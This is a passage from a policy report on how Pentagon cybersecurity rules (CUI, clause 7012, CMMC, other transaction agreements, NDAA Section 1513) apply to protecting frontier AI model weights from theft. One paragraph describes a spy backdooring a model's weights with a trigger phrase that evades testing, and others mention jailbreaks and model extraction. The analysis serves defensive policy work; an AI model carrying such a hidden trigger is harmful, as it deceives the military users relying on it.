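- Level 4 is for CUI.
- Level 5 is for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret.

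A Pentagon office that wants to give a model controlled unclassified information (CUI) needs a copy of the model in a cloud approved at Impact Level 4 or 5, rather than the lab's public website. A copy that handled Secret information in a cloud would need approval at Impact Level 6. Top Secret systems have their own approval process.

The impact levels control where the government's data may go, but not where else the lab may keep the weights.

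### Government information as the trigger

A company does not become subject to these rules by holding valuable information of its own. GAO notes that CUI excludes information a company keeps in its own systems if it did not come from an agency and was not created or held for one. A lab trains its commercial model for its own business, so the weights on its servers are normally not CUI, however damaging their theft would be. The Pentagon could not make them CUI just by marking them that way.

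Agencies can treat a company's proprietary information as controlled unclassified information (CUI) while they hold it, so a copy of a lab's model weights on a Pentagon server could be CUI while the lab's own copy remains ordinary business property.

If Pentagon staff sent CUI to the commercial copy through the lab's ordinary servers, those servers would be handling covered information. The security rules for the servers could then protect the weights as a side effect. But the lab would have a strong reason to set up a separate service for the Pentagon instead of bringing its main commercial systems under the rules.

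Even a lab that never handles CUI will probably hold some federal contract information, such as unpublished plans for delivering its product. The lab would then have to meet the 15 basic requirements, but only on the systems that handle this information, which might be its email and document storage.

The government also exempts purchases that consist solely of off-the-shelf products. ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* describes this exception for clause 7012, and the CMMC contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) includes the same exception. A product is off-the-shelf if the seller offers it to the public in substantial quantities and supplies it to the government unchanged. Access to a model over the internet might not qualify, because it is a service. Anthropic's Claude Gov models would also be hard to describe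 as off-the-shelf.

A lab that works through a partner may have no duties under clause 7012 either. The main contractor must pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose work will involve covered information, even if the subcontractor supplies a commercial product. But a lab that only hands over its weights may receive no such information. The Pentagon can also leave these clauses out by using an "other transaction" agreement, as it did with several frontier labs in 2025.

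### A model trained further on CUI

The clauses are hardest to apply to a model that a lab has fine-tuned, or trained further, on CUI. Suppose the Pentagon gives a lab controlled maintenance records for a fighter aircraft and pays it to fine-tune its model to answer mechanics' questions. The records are covered information, so the lab must protect any of its own systems that store them or use them for training.

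The fine-tuned weights could be covered as well. Clause 7012 includes information that a contractor develops in support of a contract, and its examples of technical information include data sets and computer code, but not weights. However, a model can memorize parts of its training data, and someone who stole this one might get it to reproduce the records. The weights would still have to fall into a category of CUI, such as technical information with a military use whose release the government restricts. The clause does not settle whether they do, so a careful lab would ask the contracting officer in writing and protect the weights in the meantime.

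Fine-tuning would not turn the original model into CUI. Its weights contain nothing from the aircraft records, and the lab could keep selling access to it from its commercial servers. A thief who copied those weights would have all the abilities of the Pentagon's version except those it gained from the aircraft records.

If the lab fine-tuned the model on its main research cluster, it would have to secure that cluster under the Pentagon's rules, which might also protect its unreleased models. The lab could instead rent separate machines in an approved government cloud. That would be cheaper and easier to defend, but would leave the security of the research cluster unchanged.

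### From statute to suspension

The Pentagon gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement SP 800-171 and mostly took their word that they had. A 2019 report by its inspector general found that contractors were not implementing it consistently. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten had violated the standard. Ten companies are too few to establish the failure rate across roughly 200,000 defense contractors, but the findings give little support for relying on companies' own assurances.

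Congress ordered a common cybersecurity framework in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon began CMMC that year. Companies complained that it was complicated and expensive, so the Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021. The Pentagon took until October 2024 to finish the rule establishing that version and until September 2025 for the rule putting it into contracts.

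The first phase began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Outside assessments were due to become widespread in November 2026, followed by Level 3 in November 2027 and full use of the program in November 2028. GAO warned in March 2026 that there might not be enough assessors. As of December 2025, the program had authorized only 92 assessment organizations and certified 633 individual assessors. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers if a shortage caused serious problems, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

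The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on July 13, 2026, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000. The Small Business Administration put the total cost at up to $594,000, including security improvements. Contractors handling controlled unclassified information (CUI) already had to make those improvements, so some critics were blaming CMMC for the cost of meeting an earlier requirement.

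Cost is a weak reason to exempt a frontier lab, which may spend far more than $594,000 on a single training run. But the suspension covered large companies too. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments and Level 3 from open solicitations and existing contracts.

The Pentagon then set up a task force to propose changes within 60 days. The task force asked companies how burdensome CMMC was and whether the commercial security products they already used could count toward compliance (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). Chief information officer Kirsten Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses. More than half favored the pause and some reform (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). Companies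 also complained that officials marked CUI inconsistently. Inconsistent marking could leave a lab unsure which of its systems the rules cover.

Davies argued that an occasional assessment shows only that a company complied on the day it was assessed, and wanted checks that keep pace with attackers. That would suit a lab whose systems change every week. But self-assessment is also occasional, and it lacks an independent assessor. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard.

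The review has not restored outside assessments. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with CMMC's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The website of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) lists the program as paused in its first phase, with self-assessments and selected government checks. Clause 7012 still requires contractors to protect information.

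### Penalties for false scores

A company that lies about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so an engineer who knows that a lab's security score is false has a financial reason to report it.

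In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had given the Pentagon a score of 104. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, but MORSECORP took nearly a year to correct it and by then had received a government subpoena. In May 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million over claims that Raytheon had used an inadequately protected development system on 29 defense contracts. That September, Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000 over the government's allegation that it had submitted a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not exist.

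These cases give companies a reason to be honest, but they usually begin after years of poor security. They also depend on someone noticing that a company's score doesn't match its actual security. Companies may not know how inaccurate their scores are. In August 2026, contractors doubted their own CMMC scores even as those scores reached a record high, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026).

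The act would punish a lab for a false statement about the systems its contract covers. A lab that accurately reported good security on its Pentagon network would not violate the act merely because the weights of its commercial models were easy to steal.

### The attackers these standards are meant to stop

NIST wrote SP 800-171 as a baseline for keeping CUI confidential. Its supplement, SP 800-172, adds 35 requirements for important programs that face advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying and may stay hidden in a network for months. GAO reports that the Pentagon selected 24 of these requirements for Level 3. The 24 include regular penetration tests and active searches for intruders.

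The Pentagon left out two requirements that would be especially useful against theft of model weights. One requires two people to approve critical operations, and the other requires closer screening of staff and repeated reviews of their access. The SL5 draft standard has versions of both.

Meeting all 110 basic requirements would probably give a lab much of what SL2 calls for and parts of SL3. It would not meet all of SL3, because SP 800-171 does not require interfaces that make weights hard to copy. Neither publication requires SL4's hardware limits on how fast data can leave weight storage. Level 3 is the part of CMMC aimed at the state attackers SL4 is meant to stop, but the Pentagon suspended it before its planned start.

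xAI's experience suggests what the basic requirements can miss. The federal standard it told a court it had adopted was probably SP 800-171, yet by its own account it took 17 days to discover the upload it blames on Xuechen Li.

### What they leave out about AI

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-171, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It considered the simplest arrangement, in which one company owns and uses the whole site. It found many of the existing controls still necessary but concluded that they were not designed for AI training.

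Conventional defenses concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a network. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data also move between chips, over links where security software cannot inspect the traffic. An intruder inside the cluster could therefore be hard to detect. Even where monitoring is possible, it may be too slow for the volume of data, and shutting down part of the cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

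The management network is another weak point. Operators use it to start machines, update their built-in software and control them remotely, so an attacker who took it over could spread through the cluster. The foundation recommends treating it as one of the most sensitive networks on the site.

Training also produces checkpoints, saved versions of an unfinished model that let engineers resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a lab that guards its finished weights closely could still have a nearly finished version stolen from backup storage. The foundation found that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering, and that standards for ordinary data centers rarely deal sufficiently with electromagnetic emissions.

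The foundation suggests adapting the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalog for federal systems, until someone writes a standard for AI data centers. IFP also wants the government to build on existing rules, by requiring adapted versions of CMMC Level 3, FedRAMP High and SP 800-171 at the most advanced AI facilities that receive federal assistance. But it warns that these are not a complete defense against the most sophisticated attackers, and says labs would also need direct government help, including with screening staff.

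NIST has begun its own work on the problem. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July, analyzes threats to purpose-built AI infrastructure and gaps in its security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

A NIST publication binds a contractor only when a law, rule or contract requires it, as clause 7012 does with SP 800-171. The Pentagon could add requirements based on the finished document to the same clause, and Congress has separately ordered it to plan a security framework for the AI it buys. But if the clause still applied only to systems that handle government information, even excellent AI requirements would not normally cover a lab's main training cluster.

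## Other transaction agreements and the 2025 awards to frontier labs

The Pentagon's cybersecurity clauses are part of its ordinary purchasing rules, which do not cover other transaction agreements. In 2025 it used these agreements for awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A lab that signs one has only the security duties that other laws impose or that it accepts in negotiation.

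### What an other transaction is

In law, an other transaction is a binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, so rules written only for those three do not apply to it. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) traces the authority to make these agreements to NASA's founding law of 1958. Congress gave a version of this authority to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 1989, extended it to prototypes in 1993 and made the prototype authority permanent in 2015. In March 2025 the defense secretary made other transactions a default way to buy software under one of the Pentagon's main acquisition routes, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*.

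Title 10 of the US Code contains two separate authorities for other transaction agreements. Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research, and the government should pay no more than half the cost where practicable. Section 4022 covers prototypes, and the Pentagon used it for the 2025 awards to frontier labs.

"Prototype" has a broad meaning here. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes." A lab can therefore qualify by adapting a model it already sells, as long as the project is directly relevant to the Pentagon's personnel or systems. The project must also meet one of four conditions:

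- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A nontraditional contractor has gone at least a year without performing Pentagon work subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Those standards apply in full only to companies with at least $50 million in covered awards, and contracts for commercial products do not count, so even a very large company can be nontraditional. Public records list significant nontraditional participation in all four 2025 awards, including Google's.

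If the Pentagon expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that using other transaction authority is essential to the project's success. None of the conditions for an award concerns how well the company protects its models.

### From a prototype to a production award

The Pentagon can follow a prototype project with a much larger purchase without a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company completed the project successfully. If the follow-on award will exceed $100 million, a senior official must also find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify the congressional defense committees.

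Under the Department of Defense's guide, a prototype is successful if it met the project's key technical goals, satisfied the measures of success in the agreement, or yielded an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. Officials can declare success before the whole project ends, and several Pentagon organizations can make their own follow-on awards from a single prototype.

The Pentagon could use this step to improve a lab's security by making SL4 protection for the commercial copy of the model one of the success criteria in the prototype agreement. That would give the lab a strong reason to comply before the larger award. But a project needs to pass only one of the three tests, so an official in a hurry could still approve production because the model worked well.

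The Pentagon can make the follow-on award through either an other transaction agreement or an ordinary procurement contract. A procurement contract would bring back the ordinary clauses wherever their own terms apply. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which announced OpenAI's award, also lists a procurement contract that followed from an other transaction prototype. Booz Allen Hamilton received that contract, worth up to $96 million for wireless networks used by civilian mariners, without competition because of the earlier prototype.

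Once Pentagon staff have tested a lab's model and come to depend on it, the lab can bargain harder. The guide advises officials to settle prices and the criteria for success before they choose a prototype for production. The best time to settle security terms is also before that choice.

### Which security rules still apply

The table sorts the main rules by whether they apply to a lab that signs an other transaction.

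| Status | Rules | Effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fall away with the procurement regulations | Clause 7012 on protecting covered defense information; the Pentagon's cloud security clause; the standard procedures for competitions and contract disputes | No automatic duty to report a break-in within 72 hours |
| Apply anyway | NISPOM for classified information; export controls; criminal law; bans on certain suppliers | The same duties as under an ordinary contract |
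| Bind only if the agreement includes them | NIST SP 800-171 for controlled unclassified information (CUI); incident reports; inspections; protection of commercial weights | Whatever the two sides negotiate |

The guide sets stricter rules for classified information than for CUI. If an agreement involves classified information, officials "shall" ensure that the company follows NISPOM and signs the usual security agreement. If it involves CUI, officials "shall" follow the Pentagon's instruction on CUI, but only "should" ensure that the company meets the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. A lab could therefore receive CUI under an agreement that did not require it to meet SP 800-171, although the official who negotiated that agreement would be ignoring the Pentagon's advice.

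Bans on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, the Russian company Kaspersky's software and TikTok apply to other transactions because Congress wrote them into separate statutes. The telecommunications ban, Section 889 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2019, is unusually broad because it restricts the Pentagon from dealing with a company that uses the banned equipment, even if only in its commercial business. Congress has therefore already set one security condition that covers a supplier's commercial systems and that officials cannot simply negotiate away, but it has not set one for model weights.

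The lack of a standard disputes procedure makes enforcement harder to predict. If the Pentagon believed a lab had broken a promise to log access to its weights, it would have to rely on whatever process and penalties the agreement set out. The guide also advises officials to decide in advance whether the government may change terms on its own. Without that right, the Pentagon would need the lab's consent to tighten security in response to a new threat.

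An agreement that provides for payments above $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine the company's records for up to three years after the last payment. GAO could use this right to check whether a lab had kept its security promises. But the requirement does not apply if the company signed no other agreement allowing government audits in the year before this one. The contracting office can also waive the requirement in the public interest if it notifies Congress and GAO beforehand.

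Negotiated terms can also be stronger than the ordinary clauses. Clause 7012 protects government information, which normally doesn't include a lab's commercial weights. An other transaction agreement could require the lab to protect every copy of any model it supplies, report any theft of the weights, and admit government testers to its training cluster. Section 4022 doesn't forbid such terms, but officials would have to ask for them and the lab would have to agree.

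### Four awards with a $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. OpenAI received its award on June 16, 2025, for prototypes to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains." On July 14, the office announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI and said the four companies would help it develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI systems carry out tasks with several steps (CDAO, 2025).

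The ceilings totaled $800 million, but the Pentagon committed far less at the start. It obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 percent of that company's ceiling. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, while a ceiling is the most the government may spend if it uses all its options. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the Pentagon might not use them all.

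HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, lists OpenAI's agreement (*HQ08832590012*) at $1,999,999 as of March 2026, one dollar more than at the start. Its page also shows that the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic as of August 2025, and its *HQ08832590013* lists the same for Google. The fourth record, *HQ08832590015*, has the same amount but names the recipient as AIQ Phase LLC. The date and amount suggest that this is xAI's award.

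OpenAI received more from a smaller agreement, a one-year prototype award that US Cyber Command made in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. HigherGov shows the full $3.5 million as obligated.

These sums gave the Pentagon little financial leverage over security. Breaking Defense put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion in June 2025. The initial $2 million was about 0.02 percent of that, and the full $200 million would have been 2 percent. A lab probably would not rebuild the security of its main training cluster for either amount. It might do so to win larger production awards or to protect its standing with the government.

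### What the labs agreed to deliver

The public descriptions of the work are brief, and they differ enough between companies that the four agreements probably needed different security terms.

OpenAI was to explore how its models could help analyze acquisition and program data and support cyber defense, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. *Google Wins $200m Contract with US DoD* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Google's award gave the Pentagon access to the company's cloud infrastructure and specialized AI chips. xAI said it would start building custom models, available in classified settings, for national security customers, according to Fortune (2025).

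Anthropic described a two-year prototype agreement under which it would work with the Pentagon to find promising uses for AI and then build "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data." It would also help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and would exchange technical insights and performance data with the Pentagon.

Fine-tuning on Pentagon data raises the same problem as the aircraft maintenance records. If the data were CUI, the agreement itself would have to require Anthropic to protect the systems that handled them. The agreement should also specify whether the fine-tuned weights count as CUI.

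Exchanging technical insights creates a different risk. A lab that explains to officials how it trains or adapts a model may reveal algorithmic secrets, which anyone spying on the Pentagon could then obtain.

The companies' public statements were mainly about how customers would use the models. Anthropic cited its safety testing and strict usage policies, and mentioned "accredited" versions of its product for businesses, but did not say how it would protect its weights from theft. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's uses had to fit OpenAI's usage policies. Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model, but they don't constrain someone who has stolen the weights.

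By early 2026 the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The public still knew almost nothing about the security terms of Anthropic's agreement.

### Why the terms are hard to see

The Pentagon's award notices give the recipient, value, purpose and expected completion date, but not the terms of the agreement. Officials must upload each agreement to a government document system, so contracting staff can find the text even when the public cannot.

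Section 4021 exempts some company submissions from mandatory disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act for five years after the Pentagon receives them. The exemption covers proposals and their supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. It applies to material submitted in any process that could lead to an other transaction, whether or not the process is competitive.

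A lab that described its security weaknesses in a proposal in June 2025 could therefore expect that the Pentagon could withhold the description until June 2030. Withholding it is reasonable because it would help a thief. The protection also encourages labs to be candid with the officials who evaluate them.

The five-year rule covers what a company submits rather than the agreement it later signs. Someone could request the signed agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, although the Pentagon could still withhold classified passages or confidential business information. Securities filings are a less promising source, because companies generally have to attach only contracts that are material to their business. An agreement with $2 million obligated would probably not be material to a lab with billions in revenue.

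Companies and journalists have made some contract language public. OpenAI published part of its February 2026 agreement for classified use, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes," subject to the law and certain other limits. OpenAI also said it would not supply models without their safeguards or install them on "edge devices," such as computers on drones or vehicles. It said it would run and update classifiers, which are programs that check how people are using the model.

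OpenAI said it avoided edge devices because they could make autonomous weapons possible. Keeping its models off these devices also protects the weights, because an enemy could capture a drone more easily than a guarded data center. However, this contract term covers only the Pentagon's copies.

A Reuters story carried by Rappler quotes a clause reportedly from Google's agreement for classified work, under which Google cannot control or block the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm the report. Like the passage from OpenAI's contract, this clause concerns the military's use of the model, not theft.

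In a July 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the full terms of the Pentagon's newest AI agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations (Warren, 2026). She wrote that the department had ignored earlier congressional requests for details. Her ten questions covered subjects including surveillance, autonomous weapons, target selection and model testing, but none was about how the companies protect their weights. Congressional pressure for the agreements' text has so far mostly concerned what the military may do with AI, so even a full answer might not explain the labs' own security.

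### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

Warren's letter concerned agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1, 2026, to bring commercial AI onto its classified networks. The first reports, including *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), named seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Reflection. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the list also included Oracle by May 4. SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

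OpenAI, Google and xAI develop frontier models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services on which others can run them. NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection is a startup that plans to make open-source models, and theft of the weights matters much less for it because it intends to publish them. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection before it had released an open-source model.

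The agreements allow "lawful operational use." In practice, this term lets the Pentagon decide how to use a model within the law, without added limits from the lab. It does not specify how a lab must guard its servers.

Neither Martin nor Warren identifies the legal form of the agreements. Some may be other transactions, and others may be changes to earlier contracts. Google's public-sector unit said its new classified agreement was an amendment to its existing contract, according to the report carried by Rappler. If the Pentagon can add classified work by amendment, it can add security terms for the commercial copy in the same amendment.

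The models will run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Martin reports that both handle information up to Secret, although people in the industry often use "Level 7" for Top Secret systems.

NISPOM applies to any company that gains access to the classified information on these networks, whatever the legal form of its agreement. A lab whose staff stay involved after installation, as OpenAI arranged, will normally need clearances, while one that only hands its weights to a cleared provider may not. In either case, NISPOM does not govern how the lab protects its original copy of the weights.

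The Pentagon still has a direct interest in how the lab guards the original, because every new version of a classified model begins on the lab's commercial systems. A spy who gained control of those systems could alter the weights before the lab handed them over, for example by training the model to give bad answers when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The network's isolation would not remove the change, and testing might miss it. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the lab to control who can modify the weights and to record every change. Those measures would also make the commercial copy harder to steal.

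### Flexibility and its cost

Commercial companies often avoid ordinary defense contracts because of special accounting, long procedures and unfamiliar terms. According to the guide, even a request for cost data frequently deters them. Someone who wants better security at the labs might welcome an easier route, because a lab that refuses to deal with the Pentagon accepts no contractual duties.

The guide gives examples of what this freedom can achieve. For the Global Hawk drone, DARPA gave companies a two-page description of the performance it wanted and a price limit of $10 million per aircraft. The project went from competition to being nearly ready for full production in about seven years, while comparable aircraft programs typically took two decades. In another example, the Air Force replaced the whiteboard it used to schedule aerial refueling with software, which saved about $200,000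 a day in fuel.

The office that sets policy on other transactions chose these successes. They are evidence that the method can produce useful technology quickly, but they do not show whether the companies kept it secure. According to the guide itself, an other transaction can take as long as an ordinary contract, since both sides may have to negotiate every term.

Flexibility also suits AI security because the ordinary clauses rely on standards that are poorly suited to training clusters, checkpoints and very large weight files. Negotiators could skip the requirements that make little sense for a lab and concentrate on the few that would stop a theft, such as hardware limits on outgoing data. They could also update the terms as attackers improved, without waiting years for a new regulation.

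However, all of this depends on the official who negotiates the agreement. The guide tells officials to use their own judgment rather than merely copy earlier agreements. An official who knows AI security well could get better protection than clause 7012 provides. Another, under pressure to deliver a model by the end of the month, could settle for the lab's standard practices. Two labs with equally dangerous models could then end up with very different security duties.

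Officials may not learn from one another either. A GAO report on AI purchases recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from them systematically, and all four agreed. Until they do, an official who persuades one lab to accept a strong clause on protecting its model weights may have no reliable way to share it with officials negotiating with other labs.

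Competition between labs could help the Pentagon insist on security, because with several suppliers of capable models it can turn down a company that rejects its terms. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the broad standard on lawful use. The Pentagon could apply the same pressure to get stronger security, but it would have to care about security enough to risk losing a model its staff wanted.

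The Pentagon could keep the simple accounting and the freedom to design each project while adding one fixed set of AI security terms to every agreement with a frontier lab. Congress took this approach with Section 889, which applies to other transactions even though most procurement rules do not. A similar rule for model weights would remove the official's discretion over the minimum security requirements but leave stricter terms open to negotiation. Whether Section 1513, the 2025 provision on AI security, can do this depends partly on whether its framework covers other transactions as well as ordinary contracts.

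## Section 1513 and the bills that would make AI contractors report

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy law, orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the companies that supply its AI. Congress passed it in December 2025. The section lists model weights and training methods among the things to protect and applies to agreements other than contracts, so it could close gaps in both the Pentagon's cybersecurity clauses and its other transactions. But labs have no duties under it until the Pentagon writes the requirements, and Congress set no deadline for that.

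### The framework Congress ordered

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI the Pentagon acquires, then require contractors to follow it. The framework must cover theft and accidental exposure of AI systems, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, continuous monitoring and incident reports. It must also cover insider threats, but there Congress mentioned only the Pentagon's own workforce. Because the list is a minimum, the secretary could add threats from a lab's staff, and would need to do so for the framework to stop a theft like Linwei Ding's.

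Under Section 1513, protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing the system or tampering with it. A model that could help a foreign military find software flaws would therefore need strong protection even if the Pentagon used it only to summarize emails. Clause 7012 uses a much narrower test based on whether a computer handles government information.

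Congress also told the secretary to prioritize the most capable systems, since they may interest attackers most. The strictest requirements on contractors must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems." National security systems are those that an agency or its contractor runs for purposes such as intelligence or commanding military forces, or that handle classified information.

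National security systems range from unclassified systems that can run in a commercial cloud at Impact Level 5 to isolated networks that hold Top Secret intelligence. The secretary could arguably satisfy the wording with protection close to either. A lab could not fully isolate servers that answer the public's questions online, but it could isolate the place where it stores its weights. Congress did not refer to RAND's security levels, so a lab could conceivably meet the strictest requirements without reaching SL4.

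The secretary must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's existing publications and build the framework onto Pentagon programs such as CMMC. Any extra requirements for the most capable AI should also suit the Pentagon's software in general, although they may include parts written specifically for AI. Reusing existing standards saves work, but those standards have gaps on AI training, so the parts written for AI would matter most for preventing the theft of model weights.

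### Turning the framework into contract terms

The secretary must put the framework into effect by amending DFARS, the Pentagon's procurement rules, or by "other similar action." The requirements must be narrowly tailored to the technology each company handles and what it does with that technology. A cloud provider that only hosts a finished model might have to secure its servers, while the lab that trained the model might also have to protect its training code and checkpoints.

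The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development and deployment. Congress asked for a transparent way to compare competing requirements, so that the Pentagon can get the most benefit for the least cost. For example, requiring two people to approve any copying of weights would probably cause little delay, because few engineers need to copy them. Hardware limits on outgoing data could be much more burdensome if a lab had to rebuild its storage.

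This weighing applies only to the contract rule. The framework itself must include requirements similar to those for national security systems, regardless of cost. But a secretary worried about falling behind China could apply them to very few models, or delay the contract rule, and cite the duty to weigh costs. The same duty could also support strict rules, because Congress listed US technological leadership among the things to consider, and a theft could give a rival the results of years of American research.

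*CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the requirements could become de facto standards for the wider industry. This is most likely if labs find it cheaper to run one secure system than two.

### Two readings of "covered" technology

Whether the rules protect the commercial copy of a model depends on the definition of covered technology, which is an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system." The examples Congress gave are source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

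On a broad reading, the definition includes the commercial copy. The lab made the Pentagon's copy from the weights on its own servers, and the two are identical. The list of components also makes little sense if it covers only what the Pentagon receives, because a lab that sells a model doesn't normally hand over its training code, data or methods, which stay on its commercial systems and in its researchers' heads. The framework must also reflect the damage a theft would do, which is much the same whichever copy is stolen.

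The narrow reading relies on Congress's stated purpose for the framework, to reduce risks to the Pentagon "from the use of such technologies." Theft of the commercial copy might greatly help a rival without making the Pentagon's own use of the model riskier. Congress also described the framework as covering AI systems "of the Department of Defense," and the commercial copy belongs to the lab. A lab's lawyers could add that the Pentagon often buys access to a model, and that buying a subscription is not the same as acquiring a system. On this view, the listed components would include only what the lab delivers or makes specifically for the Pentagon, such as a fine-tuned version.

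The broad reading fits the definition better, because under the narrow one several items on the list would refer to almost nothing. The stated purpose also counts against the broad reading less than it first seems to, since a thief who has the weights can search them for inputs that make the model fail, then use those inputs against the Pentagon's copy. But the secretary will choose the scope when writing the contract rule, and labs can argue for a smaller one by citing the duty to tailor requirements narrowly.

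Even on the broad reading, the rules would not cover the weights of an unreleased model that the Pentagon had not acquired, although a spy might want those weights most. A lab might protect them anyway if it trained the new model on the same cluster, and with many of the same methods, as the one it sold to the Pentagon. But it could avoid the requirements by building its newest models on separate systems.

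### Other transactions and indirect suppliers

Congress defined a covered entity as one with a "contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology. The phrase "other agreement" covers labs that develop or deploy AI under the 2025 other transaction awards.

If the Pentagon only amended DFARS, a lab could avoid the rules by signing another prototype agreement, because the amendment would not cover other transactions. The phrase "other similar action" appears to let the secretary also order the officials who negotiate these agreements to include the same requirements.

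A lab whose model reaches the Pentagon only through a partner, as Claude first did through Palantir, may have no agreement with the Pentagon, so the definition does not appear to include it. To cover such labs, the Pentagon could make its main contractors pass the requirements on to the labs that supply them, much as clause 7012 does for subcontractors that handle covered information.

### Deadlines and delays since enactment

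The Pentagon had to give Congress an update on Section 1513 by June 16, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework must include its own timeline, funding needs and measures of progress, but the Pentagon decides when to finish it. Crowell & Moring cited CMMC's slow start as a precedent.

A neighboring provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), has firmer dates. It gave the secretary 180 days to adopt an AI security policy for the whole Pentagon. The policy must address threats that include tampering, jailbreaks, malicious code in saved model files, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. The provision also required the secretary to report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026, on the Pentagon's current practices, the gaps in them and any further powers it needs. Section 1533 of the same law sets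 up a team to write standards for assessing AI models, including security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Section 1512 mainly covers how the Pentagon secures the AI it uses, so it could help protect the classified copy without giving the lab any new duties. Neither Section 1512 nor Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to publish what it sends to Congress, so labs might learn the details only when the Pentagon proposes a contract rule, which would normally go through public comment.

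The administration's wider policy makes strict requirements less likely. In July the Pentagon suspended much of CMMC. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion article in the Washington Examiner, links the suspension to President Trump's June 2 executive order, which promoted AI for cyber defense but rejected a licensing regime for AI development. Section 1513 remains in force, and the Pentagon can build the framework on something else if CMMC is not feasible. But if the new requirements relied on CMMC in its present form, labs would assess their own compliance.

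### Bills that would require reports

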